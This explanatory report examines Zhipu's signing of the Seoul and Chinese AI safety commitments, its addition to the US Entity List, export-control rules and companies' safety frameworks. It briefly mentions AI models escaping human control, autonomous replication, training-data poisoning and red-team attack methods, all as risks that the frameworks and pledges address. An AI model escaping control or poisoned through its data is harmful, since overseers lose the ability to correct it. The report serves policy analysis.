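# Chinese AI firms' frontier safety commitments and the US Entity List

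## What entity listing and frontier safety commitments are

The Entity List is a list of foreign organisations published under US trade and security law by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Anyone who sends these organisations items covered by US export rules needs a licence. Frontier safety commitments are voluntary promises by developers of the most capable AI models about how they will test their models for severe risks and what they will do if the tests go badly. No court enforces these promises. The Entity List and the commitments were not designed with each other in mind.

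Both apply to Zhipu, the Beijing company that makes the GLM language models. In May 2024 Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments), which the UK and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. In January 2025 the United States put Zhipu on the Entity List. Shutting a developer out of US technology may make it less interested in shared safety norms, which would be a problem for anyone who favours both policies. It could equally have no such effect, or even push the developer to show foreigners that it behaves responsibly.

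### How a firm gets on the list, and off it

The Entity List began in February 1997 as a warning about organisations that might divert US goods to weapons of mass destruction. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, explains that the grounds for listing have widened a good deal since. The main legal test is now in BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organisation has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests.

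This standard is easier to meet than the one for a criminal charge. The organisation need not have broken any export rule, and the activity need not involve American goods. BIS gives a non-exhaustive list of examples, including supporting terrorism, producing weapons in a way that harms US interests, and obstructing an end-use check, in which US officials verify where exported goods ended up. An organisation can also meet the test through circumstances outside its control, such as its home government repeatedly refusing to let inspectors in.

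The End-User Review Committee decides which names go on the Entity List. The Department of Commerce chairs it, and the other members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* lets any member agency propose a name, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. It adds a name by majority vote but removes or modifies an entry only by unanimous vote, so a single dissenting agency can keep a company on the list unless it is overruled on appeal. An agency that loses a vote can appeal to two more interagency bodies in turn and finally to the President.

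The company gets no hearing before it is listed. BIS may add it through a final rule without advance notice or public comment (Federal Register, 2025). The company can then write to the committee, in English and with supporting documents, to ask for removal. The licence requirement stays in force during the review, and the export rules provide no appeal against the committee's decision.

The regulation allows the committee to remove an organisation that has stopped the activities that put it on the list and is unlikely to resume them, or that no longer poses a significant risk. Foreign policy can also be a reason for removal. In January 2025 the committee removed three Indian nuclear and rare-earth organisations, and BIS's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) attributed the decision to the aim of closer energy cooperation with India. In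 the same release, Alan Estevez, then the under secretary in charge of BIS, called the list "a powerful tool that can be used to shape behavior".

The behaviour he had in mind was either supporting China's military modernisation or cooperating with the United States. Neither his statement nor the removal test mentions how carefully a company checks its AI models for danger. A listed developer that publishes an excellent safety policy therefore gains no recognised ground for removal, although it can still cite the policy in a removal request.

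### What the licence requirement covers

Once an organisation is on the list, a seller needs a licence to export an item to it, re-export the item from a third country or transfer it within one. Items include software and technology (technical know-how) as well as physical goods such as chips. The requirement also applies when the listed organisation is only the purchaser or a middleman. It covers items "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations, the main body of US export rules, including some goods made outside the United States.

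For some listed organisations, BIS requires a licence for every item under the regulations, and for others only for certain categories. The exceptions that normally let sellers ship without a licence are mostly unavailable. BIS judges each application by a policy written into the entry. The most common policy, according to BIS, is a presumption of denial, which means officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to grant the licence. Zhipu's entries combine this presumption with a licence requirement for all items, which comes close to cutting it off from US-controlled technology.

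Branches of a listed company count as part of it, but BIS has traditionally treated a separately incorporated subsidiary as unlisted unless it has its own entry. In September 2025 BIS adopted a rule that would extend the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties. It then suspended the rule, and National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* reports that the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. When the suspension ends, a company's absence from the list will be weaker evidence that it is unrestricted, because its ownership will also matter.

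The Entity List is also separate from the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, which the Department of Defense (2026) updated in June under Section 1260H of a defence authorisation act. Being on the Pentagon's list brings no formal sanctions, but it restricts Pentagon contracts with a listed company and, from 2027, purchases of its products through third parties, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*.

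### What listing does not forbid

Listing restricts what others may send to a company. It does not outlaw the company, freeze its money or ban contact with it. BIS confirms that Americans may still do business with a listed organisation, but it treats any transaction with one as a "Red Flag" that calls for extra checks. The Entity List does not prohibit buying from a listed company, and BIS has no authority over imports into the United States. Bank transfers are not prohibited either, unless they pay for an unlawful shipment. A company may also face other US sanctions through separate lists.

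Safety work consists mostly of information, and the export rules broadly exempt published material. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, generally excludes unclassified technology and software from the controls once someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting them on an open website qualifies, as does unlimited distribution at a conference that the interested public can generally attend. An author may also send a manuscript to the organisers of an open conference with the intention that it become public if accepted. An American laboratory can thus publish its safety tests, and a listed Chinese developer can download and use them.

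The rules also allow some joint work. The controls do not cover the results of fundamental research if the researchers are free to publish both results and methods, although the data that go into a project may still need a licence. BIS's *§ 734.10 Patents and standards-related activity* also exempts the writing of technical standards, but mainly for technology under the lightest controls, and only if the participants have published the standard or intend to publish it. A common testing procedure for AI models could plausibly qualify.

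The regulations do not mention signing a safety pledge. The licence requirement applies to the export, re-export or transfer of items, and a company receives no item by making a public promise. A listed company can therefore sign a safety commitment or publish a safety policy without anyone needing a licence, though BIS has not said so explicitly.

Closer cooperation can require a licence. If an American company shows non-public source code or controlled technology to an employee of a listed firm, even inside the United States, BIS may treat that as a "deemed export" and require one. An American testing group can receive a listed developer's model without a BIS licence, because BIS has no jurisdiction over imports, but giving the developer the group's unpublished test software could require one. A closed workshop carries the same risk, since the exemption for conferences depends on public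 access. Even where the law allows contact, a cautious legal department may treat the listing as a red flag and advise against contact, so a listed developer could lose outside partners without having turned any away.

### Safety frameworks and thresholds

A voluntary commitment is usually short and general. A company promises to assess severe risks, set limits and be open about how it does so. No regulator can fine the company for breaking the promise. The pressure to keep it comes from reputation, because journalists, customers, researchers and other governments can compare the promise with what the company does.

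That comparison is much easier if the company has published a safety framework, a document that states which severe risks the developer tests for, what level of risk it will not accept, and what it does when a model nears that level. The risks covered are usually help with biological or chemical weapons, serious cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. The central part of a framework is the threshold, the level of capability or risk at which it requires safeguards or a halt.

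Suppose a developer worries that its models could help an amateur plan a biological attack. It gives volunteers without laboratory training a harmless planning task of similar difficulty. With only a search engine, one in ten succeeds. The developer writes into its framework that it will not release any model with which more than three in ten succeed. With its next model, four in ten succeed. The developer must then delay the release, add safeguards and repeat the test. If more than three in ten still succeed, it must not release the model.

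The promise in this example is useful because the developer set the number before it knew the result and tied an action to it. A company that promises only to "manage biological risks responsibly" could see the same four in ten and release the model anyway without clearly breaking its promise. The delay matters even more for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies or add safeguards to them.

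### Judging willingness from the outside

Outsiders can't observe a company's willingness, only its conduct. Four kinds of conduct leave a public record, and they vary considerably in how much they burden a company and how easily outsiders can misread them.

- Signing a commitment gives a clear date and a clear text. It costs little. A missing signature is ambiguous, because the organisers may never have invited the company.
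- Publishing a safety framework takes more work and gives critics something to hold against the company later. The content matters here: a framework with thresholds and matching actions is stronger evidence than a page of principles.
- Answering outside questions or admitting outside testers exposes a company to findings it does not control. It also depends on the outsiders, whose lawyers may have advised them to stay away from a listed firm.
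- Public statements by leaders are frequent and cheap. They can show that a company still wants to be associated with safety, but a chief executive may speak very differently to a foreign summit and to a domestic audience.

In all four cases, silence is harder to interpret than action. A company may test carefully but publish nothing, either for commercial reasons or because it sees no audience for the results. A company's willingness to take part in shared norms also doesn't show that it is safe, because it can sign every commitment and still test badly.

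If a company does less of all this after its listing than before, the listing may have caused the decline, but so could other changes at the same time. Zhipu's listing came days before a new US administration took office. A company's conduct can also shift because domestic rules change, competitors release models faster, money runs short or international summits focus less on safety. These factors could also hide a real effect of listing, if domestic pressure led a company to do more safety work while listing distanced it from foreign partners.

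Comparison with unlisted firms helps because many of these influences affect them too. In another invented example, a firm publishes safety results for four of its five models in the year before its listing and for one of five in the year after, a fall of three. Over the same two years, a similar unlisted firm goes from four to two. This suggests that two of the listed firm's three lost reports reflect a general trend, and only the remaining one may be an effect of listing. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that, without the listing, both firms' reporting would have changed by the same amount.

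Comparing listed and unlisted Chinese AI developers may not reliably show how listing affects their safety commitments. BIS lists organisations that it believes threaten US interests, and a firm with close ties to the state may have had a different attitude to foreign safety norms before it was listed. There are also very few firms to compare, so one unusual company can change the result. Unlisted firms may also react to a competitor's listing. If they see it sign an international pledge and then be added to the Entity List within the year, they may conclude that signing offers no protection and lose interest as well. Listing would then have affected both groups, and the comparison would show too small an effect or none.

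The United States listed some firms years before anyone drafted a frontier safety commitment, so they have no record from before their listing to compare with. But if even one of them signs a commitment or publishes a serious framework while listed, then listing does not make participation impossible, though it may still affect how likely it is.

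## Zhipu signs the Seoul Commitments, May 2024

Zhipu and fifteen other companies signed the Seoul Commitments on 21 May 2024. This is the clearest evidence that Zhipu had made frontier safety commitments before it was added to the US Entity List.

### Zhipu in 2024

Zhipu began in 2019 as a spin-off from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Manila Times (2025) counts it among the front-runners of Chinese AI, alongside the start-ups Moonshot AI, MiniMax, 01.AI, Baichuan and StepFun, and names ByteDance and Alibaba as bigger competitors. A Reuters report in The Financial Express, *AI summit secures safety commitments from 16 cos* (2024), listed Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Xiaomi as Zhipu's backers. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Scott Singer (2025) ranked Zhipu third by market share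 among the companies that sell language models to Chinese businesses.

Zhipu's ties to the state are easier to document for later years. The Manila Times reports three rounds of state-backed funding within a few weeks in early 2025, the latest of which included 300 million yuan (about $41.5 million) from Chengdu's city government. The Beijing municipal government celebrated Zhipu's stock market debut in Hong Kong as a milestone for the capital in *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026). The funding and the debut came well after May 2024, so they are poor evidence of how close the company was to the authorities when it signed.

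### What the signatories promised

The Seoul Commitments consist of a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs, which describe a procedure that a developer should follow for each of its most advanced models. AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The developer first assesses the model's risks throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It has to consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. Where appropriate, it should also consider results from independent testers and from bodies that its home government chooses.

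The developer then sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it adequately reduces them, and monitors how close the model is to crossing one. It must explain how it arrived at the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It may define a threshold by the model's capabilities, estimated risk or the safeguards in place, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed it.

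The third and fourth paragraphs commit the developer to describing the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds, such as changes to the model's behaviour or better protection of its unreleased parameters, and to setting out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve this, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The promise covers training as well as release, which matters because thieves can steal a dangerous model that its developer never released.

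In the remaining paragraphs, signatories promise to keep improving their methods, to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, and to tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking their work, so a company could meet this promise by saying that none do.

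In the preamble, each signatory promises to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. This promise is the easiest to check. The summit took place in Paris in February 2025, and The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, gives the deadline as 10 February.

The commitments leave some room for a company that wants to do less. They apply only to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer that trails the leaders could argue that it has no such model yet. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), made no allowance for this and stated that the companies would "each publish safety frameworks" unless they had already done so. The preamble to the commitments also lets companies change their approach as the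 science develops, provided they publish the changes and their reasons.

The Seoul Commitments say that companies should seek input on their thresholds from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate, and should share with those actors the details they cannot publish. The text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Zhipu is China. Zhipu could therefore keep part of its promise through private reports to Chinese officials, and nothing in the text obliges it to send test results to the British, South Korean or US governments. It can meet its commitment on the safety framework only by publishing one.

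### Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese

Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American, according to the home countries listed in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates had two each, Canada and France had one each, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company.

Zhipu promised at the Seoul summit to set risk thresholds, but the Chinese government did not join the parallel effort between states. On the final day, 27 countries and the European Union agreed a statement setting out their ambition to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, notes that China was not among them, although it had signed the declaration of the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

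Singer reports that the creators of the Seoul Commitments approached other Chinese companies before the summit because they wanted support from the world's second AI power. He writes that the companies' absence was "not necessarily due to lack of interest", but he does not name the companies or say why they did not sign.

Singer's account of Chinese AI policy suggests two possible reasons why some Chinese companies stayed away from Seoul. Firm red lines may look too restrictive when Beijing wants to show that it supports the industry, and governance ideas last longer in China if people can trace them to Chinese roots. Singer uses both points to explain the Chinese Commitments, which 17 companies signed that December, not the absences from Seoul. But a company that wanted political cover at home could reasonably have waited for a domestic text. Companies may also have lacked time, since a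 large one may need months to clear such a promise with its lawyers and regulators. Two of the absent companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025).

It is unclear why Zhipu signed. In the UK government's announcement, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, spoke of "the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety" and the need to align AI systems with human values and ethical standards. He did not mention thresholds, halting a model or publishing a framework, and did not explain why his company had joined when its Chinese competitors had not.

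Little can be inferred from the omissions, because these statements turned out to be a poor guide to what companies later did. In the same announcement, Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the American start-up Inflection AI, said he looked forward to discussing the company's safety framework in France, but Inflection had not published one by the end of 2025.

Zhipu's academic origins may have made signing easier. The announcement also quotes Ya-Qin Zhang, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua, the university Zhipu came from. He welcomed the commitments as a step towards public transparency about AI risk. They were also welcomed by Brian Tse, founder of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, and Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher who asked for thresholds that work across companies and countries. The quotes show that a Chinese company could find respectable support at home for signing, but not that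 most Chinese experts agreed, since the British government chose whom to quote. As a start-up, Zhipu may also have had more to gain than Alibaba or Tencent from appearing on a list beside Google and OpenAI. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

Zhipu was the only Chinese firm to sign, which complicates later comparisons with its Chinese peers. Before the United States added it to the Entity List, Zhipu was by this one measure more willing than they were to make safety commitments. If its conduct later came to resemble theirs, the listing might be responsible, but Zhipu's unusual willingness could also have faded on its own.

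### How many signatories published a framework

METR, an American non-profit that studies the risks of frontier models, keeps a list of published frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A version from around March 2025 included frameworks from ten of the original sixteen signatories. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but had not addressed severe risks in a framework, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published none. This is the closest available count to the deadline, although one or two of the ten may have been a few weeks late.

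When METR updated the list in December 2025, Nvidia had published a framework, bringing the total to twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by then. The count among the original sixteen signatories was still ten.

These frameworks differ considerably in content. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which contain capability thresholds and which set conditions for stopping deployment or development. The table uses that classification for the first sixteen signatories, as of December 2025.

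| Signatory | Home | Severe-risk framework | Capability thresholds | Conditions for stopping deployment | Conditions for stopping development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | US | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Meta | US | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | US | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | US | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| G42 | UAE | yes | yes | yes | yes |
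| Amazon | US | yes | yes | yes | no |
| xAI | US | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Naver | South Korea | yes | no | yes | no |
| Cohere | Canada | yes | no | no | no |
| IBM | US | summary of practices only | – | – | – |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | on-device AI only | – | – | – |
| Inflection AI | US | no | – | – | – |
| Mistral AI | France | no | – | – | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | no | – | – | – |
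| Zhipu | China | no | – | – | – |

Only six of the sixteen had a framework with thresholds and both kinds of stopping condition, which is roughly what the Seoul text asks for. G42's framework, for example, sets one of its warning thresholds at a model that enables a person with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. Cohere's framework counts as published, but it has no capability threshold or stopping condition. It concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

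METR's classification records whether an element is present but does not grade its quality. The Midas Project graded the companies and was harsher. Nine days after the deadline, it found that ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. Meta's framework nonetheless contains every element in the table. The Midas Project gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. It also judged the risk thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies.

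Ten of the sixteen signatories published a framework, which gives the simplest base rate for Zhipu, but that figure probably overstates the effect of the Seoul promise. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks before Seoul, with Anthropic publishing its first in September 2023 and OpenAI adopting its own the same year. Of the other fourteen signatories, eight published. Only three of the seven signatories outside the United States did so, compared with seven of the nine American ones. These groups are small, so one more framework would change the percentages noticeably.

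Given these numbers, Zhipu's missing framework is weak evidence that being listed changed its behaviour. Inflection, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute also failed to publish one. None of them is Chinese, and Inflection, as an American company, cannot be on the Entity List. Companies fairly often signed and then failed to publish, possibly because they lacked staff, believed their models were not at the frontier, or lost interest after the summit.

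The most recent evidence covers fewer companies. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, graded nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven had signed the Seoul Commitments, and all of these except Zhipu and Mistral had published frameworks.

Publication has also become less voluntary for some companies since the Paris deadline. METR notes that California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and the Future of Life Institute links recent updates by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching compliance deadlines in the United States and Europe. An updated Western framework from 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of a company's willingness to publish than one from early 2025, and treating the two alike would make Zhipu look more exceptional than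 it was.

### Western developers weaken their pledges to pause

Companies can revise their frameworks after publishing them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Some revisions make a framework more precise, but others remove promises.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain red lines. Its findings draw on a panel of seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who had welcomed the Seoul Commitments two years before. According to the reviewers, Anthropic had replaced its commitment to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had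 "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Under its updated framework, OpenAI can adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had also retreated from its own.

This appears to conflict with METR's table, which lists both kinds of stopping condition for all four companies. Timing explains part of the difference, since METR's classification dates from December 2025 and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy followed in February 2026. The two organisations also assess different things. A framework can contain both a rule for stopping and a clause that lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model without them. METR would record the rule, while a reviewer judging whether the company would actually stop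 would give more weight to the clause. The reviewers' judgement is partly opinion, and the institute favours stronger restraint, but anyone can compare the old and new wording.

The fourth paragraph of the Seoul text commits each signatory not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below the thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do. A company may change its approach if it publishes its reasons, so one that made its pause depend on rivals could argue that it had kept to the letter of the agreement. But that is a much weaker promise than the one the sixteen companies made. The companies would argue that stopping alone gives the lead to a less careful developer without making anyone safer, but they could have said the same in May 2024, when they signed without such a condition.

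All four companies are American or belong to an American parent, so the Entity List had no part in their retreat. Competition and faster progress in AI are more likely causes, and Chinese developers face both. If Zhipu became less strict between 2024 and 2026, it moved in the same direction as companies that the United States never listed. The retreat may also have given developers without a framework less reason to write one, since the leading firms had shown how easily a company could withdraw its promises. The absence of a similar finding against Zhipu does not count in its favour, because it never published a pledge to pause that it could later weaken.

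## The Chinese industry's own safety commitments, December 2024

On 24 December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu, signed a domestic pledge called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺, the Chinese Commitments). The United States added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025, so the listing cannot have prompted the pledge. Concordia AI, in *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), called the pledge the strongest collective position that Chinese industry had yet taken on AI safety.

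The pledge is useful for judging the effect of listing because, unlike the Seoul Commitments, it covers most of Zhipu's Chinese competitors. But the companies made it to an organisation close to their own government, and it contains no promise to halt a dangerous model. Signing it is therefore weaker evidence that a company wants to take part in international safety norms.

### AIIA and CAICT

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, drafted the pledge and released it through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), the industry body it leads. This account of the pledge's origin comes from CAICT's 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. The two organisations are hard to separate; in July 2025, Yu Xiaohui was both president of CAICT and secretary-general of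 AIIA.

Chinese companies have reason to take AIIA's voluntary texts seriously. Singer recounts that in 2019 and 2020 AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up an earlier self-discipline pledge, and that this work later became the basis for Beijing's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs an AIIA pledge may be adapting early to a future regulation, and one that refuses may annoy the ministry that oversees the organiser. The Chinese companies that stayed away from Seoul faced neither pressure.

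CAICT and AIIA also test models with AI Safety Benchmark, which they launched in April 2024. It covers ethics, data security and the content of a model's answers. According to *AI Safety in China* (2025), Concordia AI's review of the previous year, the tests mostly concern ordinary content problems but include some questions about hazardous chemicals and hostility to humanity. CAICT says the collection has more than a million test items and over 20 methods of attack.

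The first signatories included four developers of large language models: Zhipu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI. Six came from big technology groups: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. The others were the established AI companies SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and 4Paradigm, the security company 360, the state-owned operator China Mobile, and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. The archived English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) gives their legal names, some oddly translated (DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest"). Moonshot AI, Baichuan and StepFun, three of Zhipu's start-up rivals, are not on the list.

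Some of the 17 signatories, including Huawei and SenseTime, were already on the Entity List. Their signatures show that a listed company can join a domestic safety pledge, which is unsurprising because joining requires no foreign partner. Listed and unlisted companies signed the same text on the same day, so we can't infer from the signatures whether listing makes a company less willing to sign.

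### The six commitments

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". This helps to explain why much of the pledge concerns protecting data and computers from attackers. The signatories make six commitments:

1. They will appoint a leader responsible for AI safety and set up specialised teams to assess risks. They will manage risk throughout a model's development and use, take "appropriate" safety measures when they release open-source models, and "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines".
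2. They will have experts attack their models in search of weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming, before each release or update. For large models, they will give priority to testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
3. They will protect training data from poisoning, in which someone plants false or malicious material. They will also encrypt operational data, control access to it and keep models from revealing business secrets or users' private information.
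4. They will monitor the software and hardware on which their AI systems run, try to break into them regularly, and prepare for incidents with emergency procedures, clear responsibilities and plans for improvement afterwards.
5. They will disclose how they govern safety and what their models can and cannot do, and will warn the public of potential risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means.
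6. They will research the risks of new applications such as agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and robots, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". They will share their findings and develop AI that helps to address important challenges.

Only the last commitment comes close to addressing a model escaping human control, and it commits companies to research rather than to a limit. None of the six mentions biological weapons, chemical weapons, or cyberattacks carried out with a model's help. The tests named in the second commitment would not necessarily show whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

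The phrase about "realistic" baselines comes closest to setting a threshold. In the Chinese version that CAICT published with a revised pledge in July 2025, the wording is closer to "baselines that fit actual needs". The company decides what those needs are, and it does not have to explain the baseline, publish it, or say what it will do when a model falls short.

### Comparison with the Seoul text

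*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, summarizes the Seoul signatories' promises on red-teaming and the security of model weights (a model's trained parameters). Their other promises are in the text archived by AGORA. The Seoul pledge and the Chinese industry's pledge overlap a good deal, except on thresholds.

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | Chinese Commitments |
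|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Inside and outside the company, for severe and novel threats | By dedicated experts before release or update, with priority for general abilities and use in five sectors |
| Organisation | Assigned roles, responsibilities and resources; an internal accountability framework under continuous review | A named leader and specialised safety teams |
| Transparency | A published safety framework by the summit in France; public reporting on implementation; an account of how outsiders take part, if at all | Disclosure of safety measures, capabilities, limitations and risks, with no required document or deadline |
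| Data and infrastructure security | Protection of unreleased model weights against theft, including by insiders | Protection of training and operational data, regular penetration tests and incident response |
| Open-source safeguards | No separate clause | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Thresholds | Levels at which severe risks become intolerable, with an explanation and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no requirement to explain or publish them |
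| Halting a model | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | No promise |

The Chinese text is stronger on everyday security. Its signatories promise to protect the files customers upload and to prepare for a break-in, while the Seoul signatories concentrate on protecting the model itself. The open-source clause also fills a gap, because DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers release open-weight models. The word "appropriate" leaves the choice of measures to the company, but releasing such a model with no safeguards would still break the commitment.

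The two texts differ greatly on severe risk. Suppose again that four in ten amateurs can plan a biological attack with a new model's help, and its developer had set the limit at three in ten. Under the Seoul text, the developer must reduce the risk or withhold the model. Under the Chinese text, it must have tested the model, though not necessarily for this risk, and have some process for managing risks. It could then release the model with a warning in the documentation without breaking its commitments.

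Zhipu signed both sets of commitments. In Seoul in May 2024, it had already promised to set risk thresholds and, if necessary, to stop. The December commitments added promises on data, infrastructure and open-source releases, but nothing stricter on catastrophic risk. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other companies that never signed in Seoul have accepted only the Chinese commitments, so they cannot be accused of breaking a promise to publish a safety framework.

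### How much the drafters took from Seoul

Singer believes that the Seoul Commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones, because the promises are similar and the language is sometimes identical. The Chinese commitments also fit a pattern he sees in Chinese policy, where Beijing often launches a domestic version of an international idea, in its own political vocabulary, shortly before it joins the international one. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

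Identical language does not prove that CAICT's drafters borrowed from the Seoul text, because some of that language is older. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would red-team their models, report capabilities and limitations, and use AI to help with society's greatest challenges. The Seoul text repeats these promises, so the drafters could have taken them from either text or from stock phrases in corporate AI policies.

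CAICT's own statements suggest foreign influence but do not name Seoul as the model. Its *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk governance from the same month as the pledge, says its researchers drew widely on international action and industry practice. Early in 2025 CAICT asked the signatories for details of their safety work, and Concordia AI reports that the request referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. CAICT clearly knew the Western documents well, and Zhipu, which had signed in Seoul, was among the companies it had convened. So Singer is probably right about the influence, though "directly inspired" goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

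Singer also thought the domestic pledge might be a sign that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul text, but only MiniMax and 01.AI did. CAICT still counted 20 Seoul signatories in September 2025, so the other 14 companies that had signed only the Chinese text had apparently not joined them by then.

### Why the red lines are missing

Singer attributes the missing red lines to Beijing's wish to look supportive of an industry it counts on for growth, especially after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly found that Chinese leaders had signalled concern about safety but were putting innovation and growth first. Its study examined the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer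 works at Carnegie, so the two views are not independent.

The pledge's wording fits the explanation. Its preamble describes safety as supporting "high-quality development", a standard phrase in Chinese economic policy, and does not mention giving up development when safety fails. A promise to abandon a model would, in some cases, commit a company to putting safety before development.

The Chinese government is willing to hold models back. Under rules from July 2023, developers must register chatbots and image generators before offering them to the public. Concordia AI describes a demanding process in which the developer tests its model against a bank of questions, regulators get access before launch, and both provincial and national authorities must approve. Developers had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024. This requirement is more restrictive than a company's promise to respect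 its own limits, and the government kept it in place while trying to look friendly to industry.

The idea of red lines for AI also had support in China. In Davos in January 2024, Premier Li Qiang called human control over AI a red line. That March, Chinese and Western computer scientists meeting in Beijing proposed five, including autonomous replication and help with weapons development. CAICT, which drafted the pledge, discussed biological and chemical misuse and loss of control in reports in September and December 2024, but left these dangers out of the pledge.

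A narrower version of Singer's explanation fits these facts better. Registration mostly screens for political content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, and officials make the decision. Beijing may accept restrictions it controls but see little reason to encourage companies to adopt their own for catastrophic risk.

The pledge may also lack a threshold because of who signed it. A telecoms operator or a facial-recognition company such as Megvii has little use for a threshold on help with biological weapons, and a text that all 17 companies could sign would tend to cover things they all do, such as protecting data. There is no direct evidence for this explanation. Haste is unlikely to be the reason, because CAICT revised the pledge seven months later and still did not add a threshold.

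### What the signatories disclosed in July 2025

The pledge had no timetable, but CAICT soon asked the signatories to describe their work by 15 March 2025 so that it could compile good practice for the industry. The descriptions were to include the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for evaluation. CAICT also encouraged the signatories to share their methods for evaluating risk.

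According to CAICT, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices on a CAICT website in July, so at least one of them was not among the first 17 signatories. The disclosures covered team structures, risk management plans, safety baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures, and together they touched on all six commitments. Companies disclosed an average of fewer than two and a half practices each, so if each practice addressed one commitment, the average company reported on less than half of the pledge.

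CAICT's report does not reproduce the disclosures or name the companies behind them. Elsewhere it gives examples of company practice, which may or may not come from the same exercise:

- China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on the risks of AI infrastructure and services.
- Tencent has built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI component for security flaws.
- iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and tries to break into it.
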